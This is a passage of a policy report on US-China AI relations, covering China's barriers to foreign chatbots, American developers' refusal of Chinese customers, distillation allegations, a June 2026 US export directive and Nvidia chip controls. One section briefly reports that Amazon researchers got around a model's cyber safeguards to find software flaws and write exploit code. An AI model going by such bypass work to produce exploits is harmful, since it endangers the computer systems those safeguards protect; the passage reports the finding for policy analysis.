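The Chinese objection comes from Cai's conditions, because Washington would be using its control over technology to impose safety rules, which is close to what she says China would not accept. China may also want American chips less than it did. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own. He has an interest in playing down the effect of the controls, but if he is right, Washington has less to bargain with.

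The record so far shows no such bargain. China did not mention chips in any of the eight outcomes it listed in September. In November, Washington tightened its controls the same week Trump announced the guardrails, and neither government publicly linked the two.

### Who would follow through

Even a good agreement would need officials who could carry it out. Triolo argues that the dialogue will have to work through many agencies with overlapping mandates. Asia Society develops this point by describing an "expertise-authority gap", in which the ability to test AI models and the authority over them often belong to different people.

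CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government outside the intelligence agencies, but developers take part voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its position is also insecure. The White House removed its new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but as an intelligence service it is an awkward partner for China. Bessent leads the talks with a small staff from a department that has little experience with AI.

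An executive order in June began to fill the gap by asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to test powerful models before release. That process is also voluntary and deals mainly with cyberattacks.

Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) apply only to public AI services, and the foreign ministry negotiates but does not test models. Other ministries, the security services and the army have an interest in the subject, but none has a clear mandate to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

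This would matter as soon as someone used the incident channel. If Washington warned that a Chinese laboratory's agents were attacking American computers, the official in Beijing who took the call would need to find the laboratory, understand the fault and order the laboratory to stop the agents. That would probably involve at least three organisations.

Asia Society expects any working system to take one or two years to build, with separate arrangements for technical talks and political oversight. It suggests that it might be easier to start with biological and nuclear risks than with cyberattacks, where each side suspects the other of spying. The US Department of Energy has relevant experience because it has secretly tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. China would need to choose a counterpart to the department.

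## Chinese rules that keep foreign AI services out

In practice, a foreign company cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public from abroad, although no Chinese law bans foreign AI services by name. To offer one from inside the country, it needs Chinese permits and usually a Chinese partner, and it must censor the chatbot's answers.

The table lists the obstacles that Chinese rules would pose to a Canadian company trying to offer an AI service in China, in the order the company would meet them. The example assumes that neither the company's management nor the Canadian government objects. "Interim Measures" means the 2023 rules on public generative AI services. The table uses the Cybersecurity Law's original numbering, which changed under a revision in force since January 2026.

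| Obstacle | Main provisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network blocking | Cybersecurity Law, Article 50; Interim Measures, Article 20 | Forbids, in practice, a service run only from abroad |
| Telecommunications licence | Telecommunications Regulations, Article 7 | Forbids business without a licence; delays a company that can get one |
| Foreign-ownership limit | Foreign Investment Law, Article 28; rules on foreign-invested telecommunications companies, Article 6 | Forbids majority foreign ownership of many online services |
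| Registration | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Delays; forbids the launch if the regulator refuses |
| Content duties | Interim Measures, Articles 4, 9 and 14 | Burdens |
| Personal data and data exports | Personal Information Protection Law, Articles 38 to 40; Data Security Law, Article 31 | Burdens; can forbid a particular transfer |
| State access to data | Interim Measures, Article 19; Data Security Law, Article 35; National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | Burdens, and may deter a company altogether |

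### Network blocking

A foreign AI company that leaves its website open to Chinese users may still find it blocked, because China filters traffic where its networks connect to the rest of the world. The filters can return a false address when someone looks up a blocked site, discard traffic to the site's servers, or cut a connection after reading the site's name in the unencrypted data sent at the start. The authorities can block a site without a court order. They publish no list of blocked sites and rarely give reasons.

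The Interim Measures extend this power to AI services offered to the public, wherever the provider is based. If a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese law, Article 20 requires the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

Article 20 does not itself ban AI services supplied from abroad, so one that obeyed every rule could in theory stay online. But a commercial service needs a telecommunications licence, and only a company established in China can hold one. A chatbot run entirely from Canada would therefore almost certainly break at least one rule.

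The company also could not avoid the measures by selling its model to Chinese app developers, because the definition of a provider includes one that works through a programming interface (Library of Congress, 2023). Some people would still reach the chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises the destination of their traffic. The company could not build a normal business on these customers, because rules from 1996 require all cross-border connections to use state-approved channels, and police have fined individuals for using others.

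### The licence and the Chinese partner

The company's next step is to set up in China and apply for a value-added telecommunications licence. Value-added services, such as data centres and search engines, run on top of the basic phone and data networks. Before a pilot scheme began in 2024, foreigners could own at most 50 percent of a company providing these services, according to China Briefing's *China to Relax Foreign Ownership Limits in Value-Added Telecommunication Services*. The cap still applies outside the pilot, with a few exceptions such as e-commerce.

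Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires foreign investors in generative AI to obey existing investment laws, with no special ban or exemption for AI. The relevant restrictions are in the "negative list", the government's catalogue of industries that are closed or restricted to foreign investors. The 2024 edition kept the general 50 percent cap and closed online news, publishing, video and most online culture to foreign investors entirely. A chatbot that summarised the news or generated films could fall within one of the closed fields.

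The Canadian company could form a joint venture with a Chinese partner, or it could use contracts to control a Chinese-owned company that holds the licence. Foreign investors in Chinese internet companies have used such contracts for more than two decades, but the government has tolerated them without clearly approving them, and a Chinese court might not enforce them. Either way, the Canadian company would lose some control over the service.

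### Registration and the foreign products that passed

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required a security assessment for every public generative AI service. The final version is narrower, as the Library of Congress explains, but it would still cover the Canadian company's chatbot.

The CAC may take down services that launch without registration, particularly those with many users or illegal content, and app stores have to check compliance before they list an app, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

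The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps and functions that call a registered model had completed the shorter local procedure, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 registered services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. The CAC therefore registered 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, so the procedure is not a serious bottleneck for Chinese companies as a group.

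A few foreign companies have passed the state filing too. In November 2025 Beijing's city government announced that a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant was the first product of its kind from a foreign enterprise approved in the city, and one of the first in the country. But the assistant runs on a Chinese model, Skylark, from ByteDance's domestic business Douyin, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

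On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China cleared seven AI services for smartphones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. They were the first it had approved specifically for phones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* that an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai applied for the approval of Apple Intelligence and that the registered models run on the phone itself.

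Apple's service also uses Alibaba's models, but the official record for Apple's folding phone lists the two under separate registration numbers (China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026)). This suggests that the CAC has registered a model Apple developed, though a registration number identifies a service, not who trained its model. The first features are limited to translation, writing tools and photo clean-up. No leading foreign chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is known to have been registered.

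Apple's experience also shows how long a foreign company may wait for approval. If the digits 20250616 in its registration number are the application date, approval took 13 months. In October 2026, Apple Intelligence had still not reached users in mainland China, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026).

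The Canadian company could save time by building its chatbot on a registered Chinese model and using the shorter procedure, but the chatbot would then carry the company's brand without using its AI. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, warns in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that changing the model's weights or running it independently may still require full registration.

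### Content duties

Chinese law treats the provider of a generative AI service as the producer of what the service generates, so the provider could not defend a forbidden answer by saying that a user had asked for it. Article 4 forbids the same violations of "core socialist values" that the registration test screens for.

If the chatbot gives an illegal answer, the company must stop and remove it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it), and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, keep records of what they did, and report them. Chinese providers have the same duties.

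A foreign company could manage the technical work by training a separate Chinese version of its model and filtering the answers. Reporting users to the authorities would be harder to accept. If a user went to prison for what they had typed, the company would have to explain its role to its employees and to politicians at home. Its managers in China would also risk prosecution. Chambers reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, faces criminal prosecution over AI-generated pornographic content.

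### Personal data and state access

People tell chatbots about their health, money and families. If the company runs its model in Canada, all of this leaves China. The exporter's obligations depend on how many people's data it sends abroad in a calendar year, under rules that the CAC relaxed in March 2024:

| Personal data sent abroad since 1 January | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people | No special procedure |
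| Ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
| Ordinary data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | A security assessment by the CAC |

Sensitive data includes medical and financial details, so a chatbot could need an assessment long before it had a million users. The CAC has 45 working days to complete one, or longer in complicated cases, and it can refuse. Transfers needed to carry out a contract with the user, such as booking a foreign hotel, are exempt. The company could argue that answering a question is similar, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument. Data that officials class as "important" to national security or the economy needs an assessment however little of it the company exports.

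Running the model in a Chinese data centre would avoid most of these transfers, but it would also put the model's weights in China, where thieves or officials could reach them more easily. For developers of proprietary models, this may be a worse risk than any posed by the data rules, though it is a much smaller risk for developers that publish their weights.

The state's powers to demand information range from narrow to very broad. Inspections under the Interim Measures cover training data and algorithms, and officials must keep what they learn confidential. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. The National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work.

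Canada and the United States can also compel companies to hand over data, but companies there can usually contest a demand before an independent court, while in China they have little prospect of resisting one. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's permission. If a Canadian judge ordered a company to produce such data, the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

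### Google's withdrawal

Google dealt with most of these problems before generative AI existed. It opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, in January 2006, used a licence held by a Chinese company, and removed results that the government banned. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property in an attack from China and had tried to read the email of human-rights activists. It announced that it would no longer censor its results. In March it began sending users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, and China later blocked its main services.

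Google had worked under the rules for four years, so they alone did not drive it out. It left when the attack made the drawbacks of staying seem too great.

Google later worked on returning to China. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search app for the Chinese market. Employees protested, American politicians objected, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. Google never launched the app, so nobody learned whether Beijing would have approved it. This opposition at home had become as much of an obstacle as the Chinese rules, and the Canadian company could expect some of the same pressure.

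### How far the openings reach

China has been loosening its limits on foreign ownership. A pilot scheme that the industry ministry announced in April 2024 lets foreigners fully own companies that provide certain services from Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. Foreign ownership had been capped at 50 percent for some of those services, and others had been closed to foreign-invested companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits*.

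The first 13 companies received approval in early 2025. Those in Shanghai planned to work in areas such as digital healthcare, financial technology and human resources software, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). By June 2026, 166 companies had approval and could serve customers throughout China (Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026)). The number has grown quickly, but China has more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecommunications companies in all, according to Digital Watch's *China widens access to value-added telecom services for foreign companies*.

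The scheme helps with the infrastructure for AI more than with AI services. CMS's *China expands foreign investment in value-added telecommunications services through pilot programme* lists what it covers:

- data centres, content delivery networks and internet access
- online data and transaction processing
- platforms that publish and deliver information, except for news, publishing, audiovisual and cultural services
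- information protection and processing.

A public chatbot resembles two classes of service in China's telecommunications catalogue, information search and real-time interaction, and neither is on this list. The Canadian company could therefore own a data centre outright and rent computing power to Chinese AI developers, but it would probably still need a Chinese partner for the chatbot. Officials could instead class the chatbot as information processing, but the company would still need CAC registration, because the pilot changes only the industry ministry's ownership rules.

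Foreign firms have two other possible ways into the market if they offer something other than an online chatbot. One is to supply models for internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. A Chinese bank could therefore let its staff use an unregistered foreign model, although the data rules would still apply and the supplier might still need a licence. The other is Apple's approach of running a model on the customer's own phone. Such a model does not need to send conversations abroad, and it may not count as an online service that needs a telecommunications licence. The CAC registered three more phone services in September and October 2026, but frontier models are far too large to run on a phone.

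### Control, security or protection

Political control of information is the best explanation for registration and the content duties. The registration test focuses on unlawful content and applies to Chinese and foreign companies alike. The exemption for internal use also fits this explanation, because a foreign model used only by a bank's employees would not be influencing the public. The employees could still type valuable secrets into it, which ought to worry a regulator concerned about spying. The pilot scheme fits too, since it opened data centres to foreign owners but kept them out of news, publishing and video.

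National security better explains the limits on data exports and the state's access to data. Article 1 of the Interim Measures, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists safeguarding national security as one of their purposes. But Chinese law defines national security to include the safety of the political regime, so a ban on subversive content also counts as a security measure. Security is a separate explanation only if it means protecting secrets and infrastructure from foreign powers. In that narrower sense, it explains the data rules and perhaps the ownership cap, but not the list of forbidden political topics.

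The ownership cap looks most like protection of domestic industry, because it applies only to foreign investors. However, it dates from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and had no AI industry to protect.

Network blocking is harder to classify. Its legal purpose is to stop banned information, but it also removed Google as a rival to the Chinese search company Baidu. It helps Chinese chatbots too, by keeping ChatGPT away from more than a billion internet users. Beijing may well value that result without having designed the rules to produce it. The rules also held back Chinese developers. Baidu could not open its chatbot to the general public until the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

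The phone approvals are further evidence that protecting Chinese companies is not the main motive. The CAC cleared Apple and Samsung on the same day as Huawei, Xiaomi and three other Chinese manufacturers, although it could have helped the Chinese companies by making the foreign ones wait longer. The wait still hurt Apple, because Chinese manufacturers could already offer AI features that ran on registered models in the cloud.

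A much better test would be an application from a leading foreign developer that accepted censorship, a Chinese partner and local data storage. If the CAC refused to register that developer's chatbot but approved weaker Chinese ones that gave similar political answers, control of information could not explain the decision. No such application is publicly known, and the leading American developers have ruled one out for now by excluding Chinese customers.

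## Why American AI companies refuse Chinese customers

American law does not generally stop AI companies from selling Chinese companies access to their models. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. American AI companies therefore refuse Chinese customers mostly by choice, though Washington has pressed them to do so.

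People use "ban" for three different things. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped offering Claude to Chinese-owned companies outside China, some of which had been using it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to two of its models without a licence. Only this last ban was a government order, and it lasted 18 days and covered every foreign country.

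### The companies' current terms

OpenAI lists the places where developers may use its programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to its models. The list includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI gives no reasons for leaving a place out, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used in places not on the list. The same warning applies to ChatGPT, and travelers to an unsupported country may have trouble logging in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

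Until mid-2024, some requests from China still reached OpenAI's API, although OpenAI had never officially offered the service there. OpenAI then announced "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* reported, and the block began on 9 July.

Anthropic also began by restricting access by location, and its terms for customers of Google's cloud allowed them to use Claude only in supported countries (Anthropic, 2024). On 4 September 2025 it added a rule that excludes Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. No major American AI company had done this before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, and the rule also covers companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*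 now require customers to help verify their identity when asked, and allow the company to suspend those who break the regional rules.

Google does not list mainland China or Hong Kong among the places where the Gemini API is available. But it tells developers in unlisted places to try the version sold through its cloud business, and it told the Financial Times that its AI tools are available in Hong Kong. A place's omission from Google's list is therefore weaker evidence that the company refuses customers there than omission from OpenAI's list would be.

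| Customer or use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in mainland China | No access | No access | Not on the Gemini API list |
| Chinese-controlled company in Singapore | Access in some cases, with monitoring | No access | Access |
| Training a rival model on the outputs | Restricted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI defended its more permissive approach by saying, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse.

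### A Singapore company with a Beijing owner

Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to use Claude. A holding company owns 60 percent of it, and a Beijing company owns 80 percent of the holding company. The Beijing company's indirect stake in the Singapore company is 48 percent (80 percent of 60 percent). But because each company in the chain owns a majority of the next, the Beijing company can normally choose the people who run both the holding company and the Singapore company.

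Anthropic's rule excludes the Singapore company because the Beijing company controls it. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) bars organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places such as China. This "includes" entities more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Majority ownership is only one way to fall under the rule, so it still applies at 48 percent.

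The announcement does not explain how to calculate an indirect stake. The method matters only if no single owner has control, as in the third row of the table. The US Treasury assesses ownership one link at a time when it applies sanctions to the subsidiaries of a sanctioned company, and Anthropic may do the same.

| Owners of the Singapore company | Result under Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| A holding company with 60%, in which a Beijing company has 80% | Excluded, because the Beijing company has control |
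| Three unrelated Beijing companies with 20% each | Excluded, because their stakes add up to 60% |
| Three unrelated Singapore holding companies with 20% each, in which three different Beijing companies have 80% each | Unclear: the Chinese share is 48% if multiplied and 60% if counted link by link |
| A Beijing company with 45% and shares that let it appoint most directors | Probably excluded, because it has control |
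| A Beijing company with 30% and no special rights | Allowed, if nobody else in China has control |
| A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, with 100% | Probably allowed, since the owner is neither a company nor in China |

The Singapore company in the original example could still apply to OpenAI or Google.

### Duties to the Chinese state

Anthropic's main argument for the ownership rule is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff want. The legal premise is sound, given China's National Intelligence Law.

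It is less clear how much the state would gain from a company's access to Claude. A customer receives answers but not the model's weights, so officials could demand only the company's conversations with Claude or the use of its account. Use of the account would matter if it gave access to a model with fewer safeguards. An ordinary account is much less useful, because an intelligence officer could open one under a false name.

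The argument from China's intelligence law would also justify a much wider ban than Anthropic's. The law applies to citizens as well as companies, but Anthropic's ownership rule does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris. Anthropic's announcement cites no case in which officials forced a foreign subsidiary to hand something over. The legal duty is a good reason for caution with sensitive products, but it does not by itself justify excluding every Chinese-owned design studio or logistics firm.

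### Military and police use

Anthropic also fears that Chinese-owned customers will use Claude to build products that end up serving China's military or intelligence services. The Pentagon's list gives this concern some support in the case of the largest companies, but being listed is only an accusation, and Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

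The evidence of use by the police is more direct. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

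This case supports both sides of the argument. Someone working with the Chinese police wanted an American model and got access to one, although OpenAI does not offer its services in China. But OpenAI learned about the operations only because the user chose its service. It would have seen nothing if the user had run an open-weight model on a police computer.

Refusing Chinese customers gives the most protection against uses that Chinese models are not yet good enough for. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, so most of this protection is temporary.

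### Distillation

Of Anthropic's reasons for refusing Chinese customers, distillation is the only one for which companies have published large figures. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In June 2026 it told the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. The same month, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government.

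On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

#### What the numbers mean

Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 1,150 interactions per account. A programmer who used Claude all day could reach that within weeks, so individual accounts may have looked normal. The strength of the accusation depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts to one another and to Alibaba.

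How much 28.8 million interactions matter depends on the stage of training. If each answer had 1,000 words, they would total about 29 billion words, a tiny amount compared with the trillions from which a large model first learns language. But developers use much smaller collections later, to teach a model to reason or write software. In January 2025 DeepSeek taught several smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples prepared using its own R1 model. Anthropic's figure is 36 times as large. Alibaba could have used that many answers to improve a model substantially, although the count does not show how many it used for training, if any.

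#### Chinese replies

Alibaba had not commented on Anthropic's allegation by July. In talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

The officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. DeepSeek's use of R1 is an ordinary example, since a developer may do what it likes with its own model. But calling distillation standard does not answer the American complaint, which is about permission. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude, and fraudulent accounts would hide who was doing it.

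#### How much distillation explains

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) suggest that American chip restrictions helped close the gap by forcing China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI.

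Published counts of accounts and questions do not show how much the answers improved any Chinese model. Actually cutting off the supply of answers would be a better test, but that has not happened yet. OpenAI was still finding suspected distillation in June 2026, two years after it blocked API traffic from China.

The evidence is also a better argument for banning distillation than for banning Chinese customers. By March 2024, Anthropic had already forbidden all customers to train competing models. The ownership rule adds protection only against companies that sign up under their real names, and a company planning large-scale distillation has good reason not to. Anthropic could reply that checking who owns a customer is easier than proving what the customer did with millions of answers, and that by the time it finds proof, the customer already has them.

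### Commercial rivalry

Companies rarely cite competition as a reason for refusing customers, but Anthropic came close in 2025, when it warned that Chinese-controlled firms could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

Competition alone does not explain Anthropic's ownership rule, since OpenAI and Google have the same Chinese competitors and still serve some of them in Singapore. An Anthropic executive also acknowledged that the company would lose some business to other companies because of the rule. Competition better explains why Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models, since that clause applies to American customers too.

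The rule could still serve Anthropic's wider interests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei has publicly called for technological sanctions on China. Anthropic would find it awkward to ask Washington to deny Chinese developers chips while selling them Claude. Stricter chip controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic therefore has both security and commercial reasons to support the controls, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each matters.

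### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

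Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because Lutnick's order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check each user's nationality. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

#### Who lost access

The directive applied based on nationality as well as location, so it affected different people than the companies' own rules did. The table shows how each rule applies to four people.

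| Person | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from Singapore at a Chinese-controlled company there | Access possible | No access | No access without a licence |
| American at a Chinese-controlled company in Chicago | Access possible | No access | Not restricted |
| Chinese citizen at a French company in Paris | Access | Access | No access without a licence |
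| American visiting Beijing | No access | No access | No access without a licence |

In practice the American in Chicago lost access too, because Anthropic had switched the models off.

#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

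Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that Kimi could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already supplied. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

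#### How it ended

The department eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

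On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

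Chinese customers gained nothing from the end of the order, because Anthropic's own terms still excluded them.

#### The legal precedent

The order could matter more for what it implies about the department's powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long treated online use of software as outside export law, because the customer receives neither the program nor its source code. The department had confirmed this view in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

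Lutnick instead treated access to a model as an export. His order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia, but it applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

If the department is reading the law correctly, it could order an American developer to refuse Chinese customers under existing law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He said his bureau had not needed other departments' approval to send the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

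The US government can also get companies to limit access without ordering it. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Costs and objections

#### Lost revenue

Anthropic estimated that the ownership rule would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The company was worth $183 billion at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so it could afford the loss. A smaller developer with many Chinese-owned customers might not be able to.

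#### Innocent users

Most employees of Chinese-owned companies abroad have nothing to do with spying or distillation, but the ownership rule applies to all of them. People willing to lie about who they are can sometimes get through. Google conceded to the Financial Times that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user, and Anthropic announced new measures in July 2026 to close loopholes in its rules.

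OpenAI monitors its customers and suspends those it suspects, which is fairer to honest companies but gives dishonest ones time to collect answers before OpenAI notices.

The June directive affected many more people. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they conclude that such an order locks most engineers at leading American laboratories out of their own models. They say that up to 70 percent of the laboratories' technical staff are foreign-born, but American export law does not count citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. Locking out even a much smaller share would still have disrupted Anthropic's work.

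#### Customers pushed to Chinese models

Chinese companies have used each restriction to attract customers. After OpenAI announced its block in 2024, they urged developers to switch to their products. Within hours of Anthropic introducing the ownership rule, Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered Claude users a switching kit at a fraction of Claude's price, according to *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* in Tom's Hardware.

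The same thing happened in June 2026. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's order, promising access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the episode that depending on American AI is a risk.

The evidence for a lasting shift is weaker. Chinese open-weight models reportedly rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But much of that rise must have come before June 2026, and low prices and open weights are at least as likely an explanation. Z.ai may have timed the release of GLM-5.2 to take advantage of the order, but it could not have built the model in a day.

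Inside mainland China, the American terms probably change few people's choice of chatbot, because Chinese rules keep foreign chatbots out anyway. The terms can matter more to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, which can choose among Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models. If only Anthropic refuses it, the company may buy from OpenAI instead. If OpenAI and Google also refused, it would probably use a Chinese model, and Chinese developers would gain the revenue and the experience of serving it.

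#### Fewer safety contacts

The restrictions could also reduce contact between American and Chinese safety researchers, but there is little evidence that they have. The terms apply to product use, so researchers can still meet and publish together. Concordia AI's risk monitor includes the GPT and Claude models, so the terms have not stopped all testing by Chinese organisations.

The terms make some useful work harder. A university in Beijing that wants to check an American safety result on Claude cannot simply buy access. The two governments have discussed exchanging methods for testing models, but Chinese specialists would need special permission to try those methods on Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI could solve much of this problem by giving named safety institutes supervised access, with limits on the number of questions to prevent distillation.

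## What foreign technology firms still sell in China

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are missing from mainland China, but many large American technology companies still do business there. Their presence takes four main forms:

- selling hardware, such as chips, on which the buyer can run any software
- selling a service through a Chinese partner, which holds the licence and operates it
- running a product on a Chinese company's AI model
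- keeping a research laboratory, whose staff may sell nothing in China.

One company can do several of these at once. Microsoft has both a partner and a laboratory in China, while Tesla builds cars in Shanghai and equips them with a voice assistant that uses Chinese models. What a company supplies in China and which government limits it therefore matter more than whether it has a presence there.

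### Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. The US and Chinese governments have both restricted its sales to China, and since late 2025 China's restrictions have often been tighter.

#### From the A100 to the H200

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department rewrote the rule to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was better at running models than at training them.

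In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that its H20 chip also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By the measure used in American export rules, the H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The Commerce Department agreed in January 2026 to review applications one by one, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that Washington could collect a 25 percent tariff.

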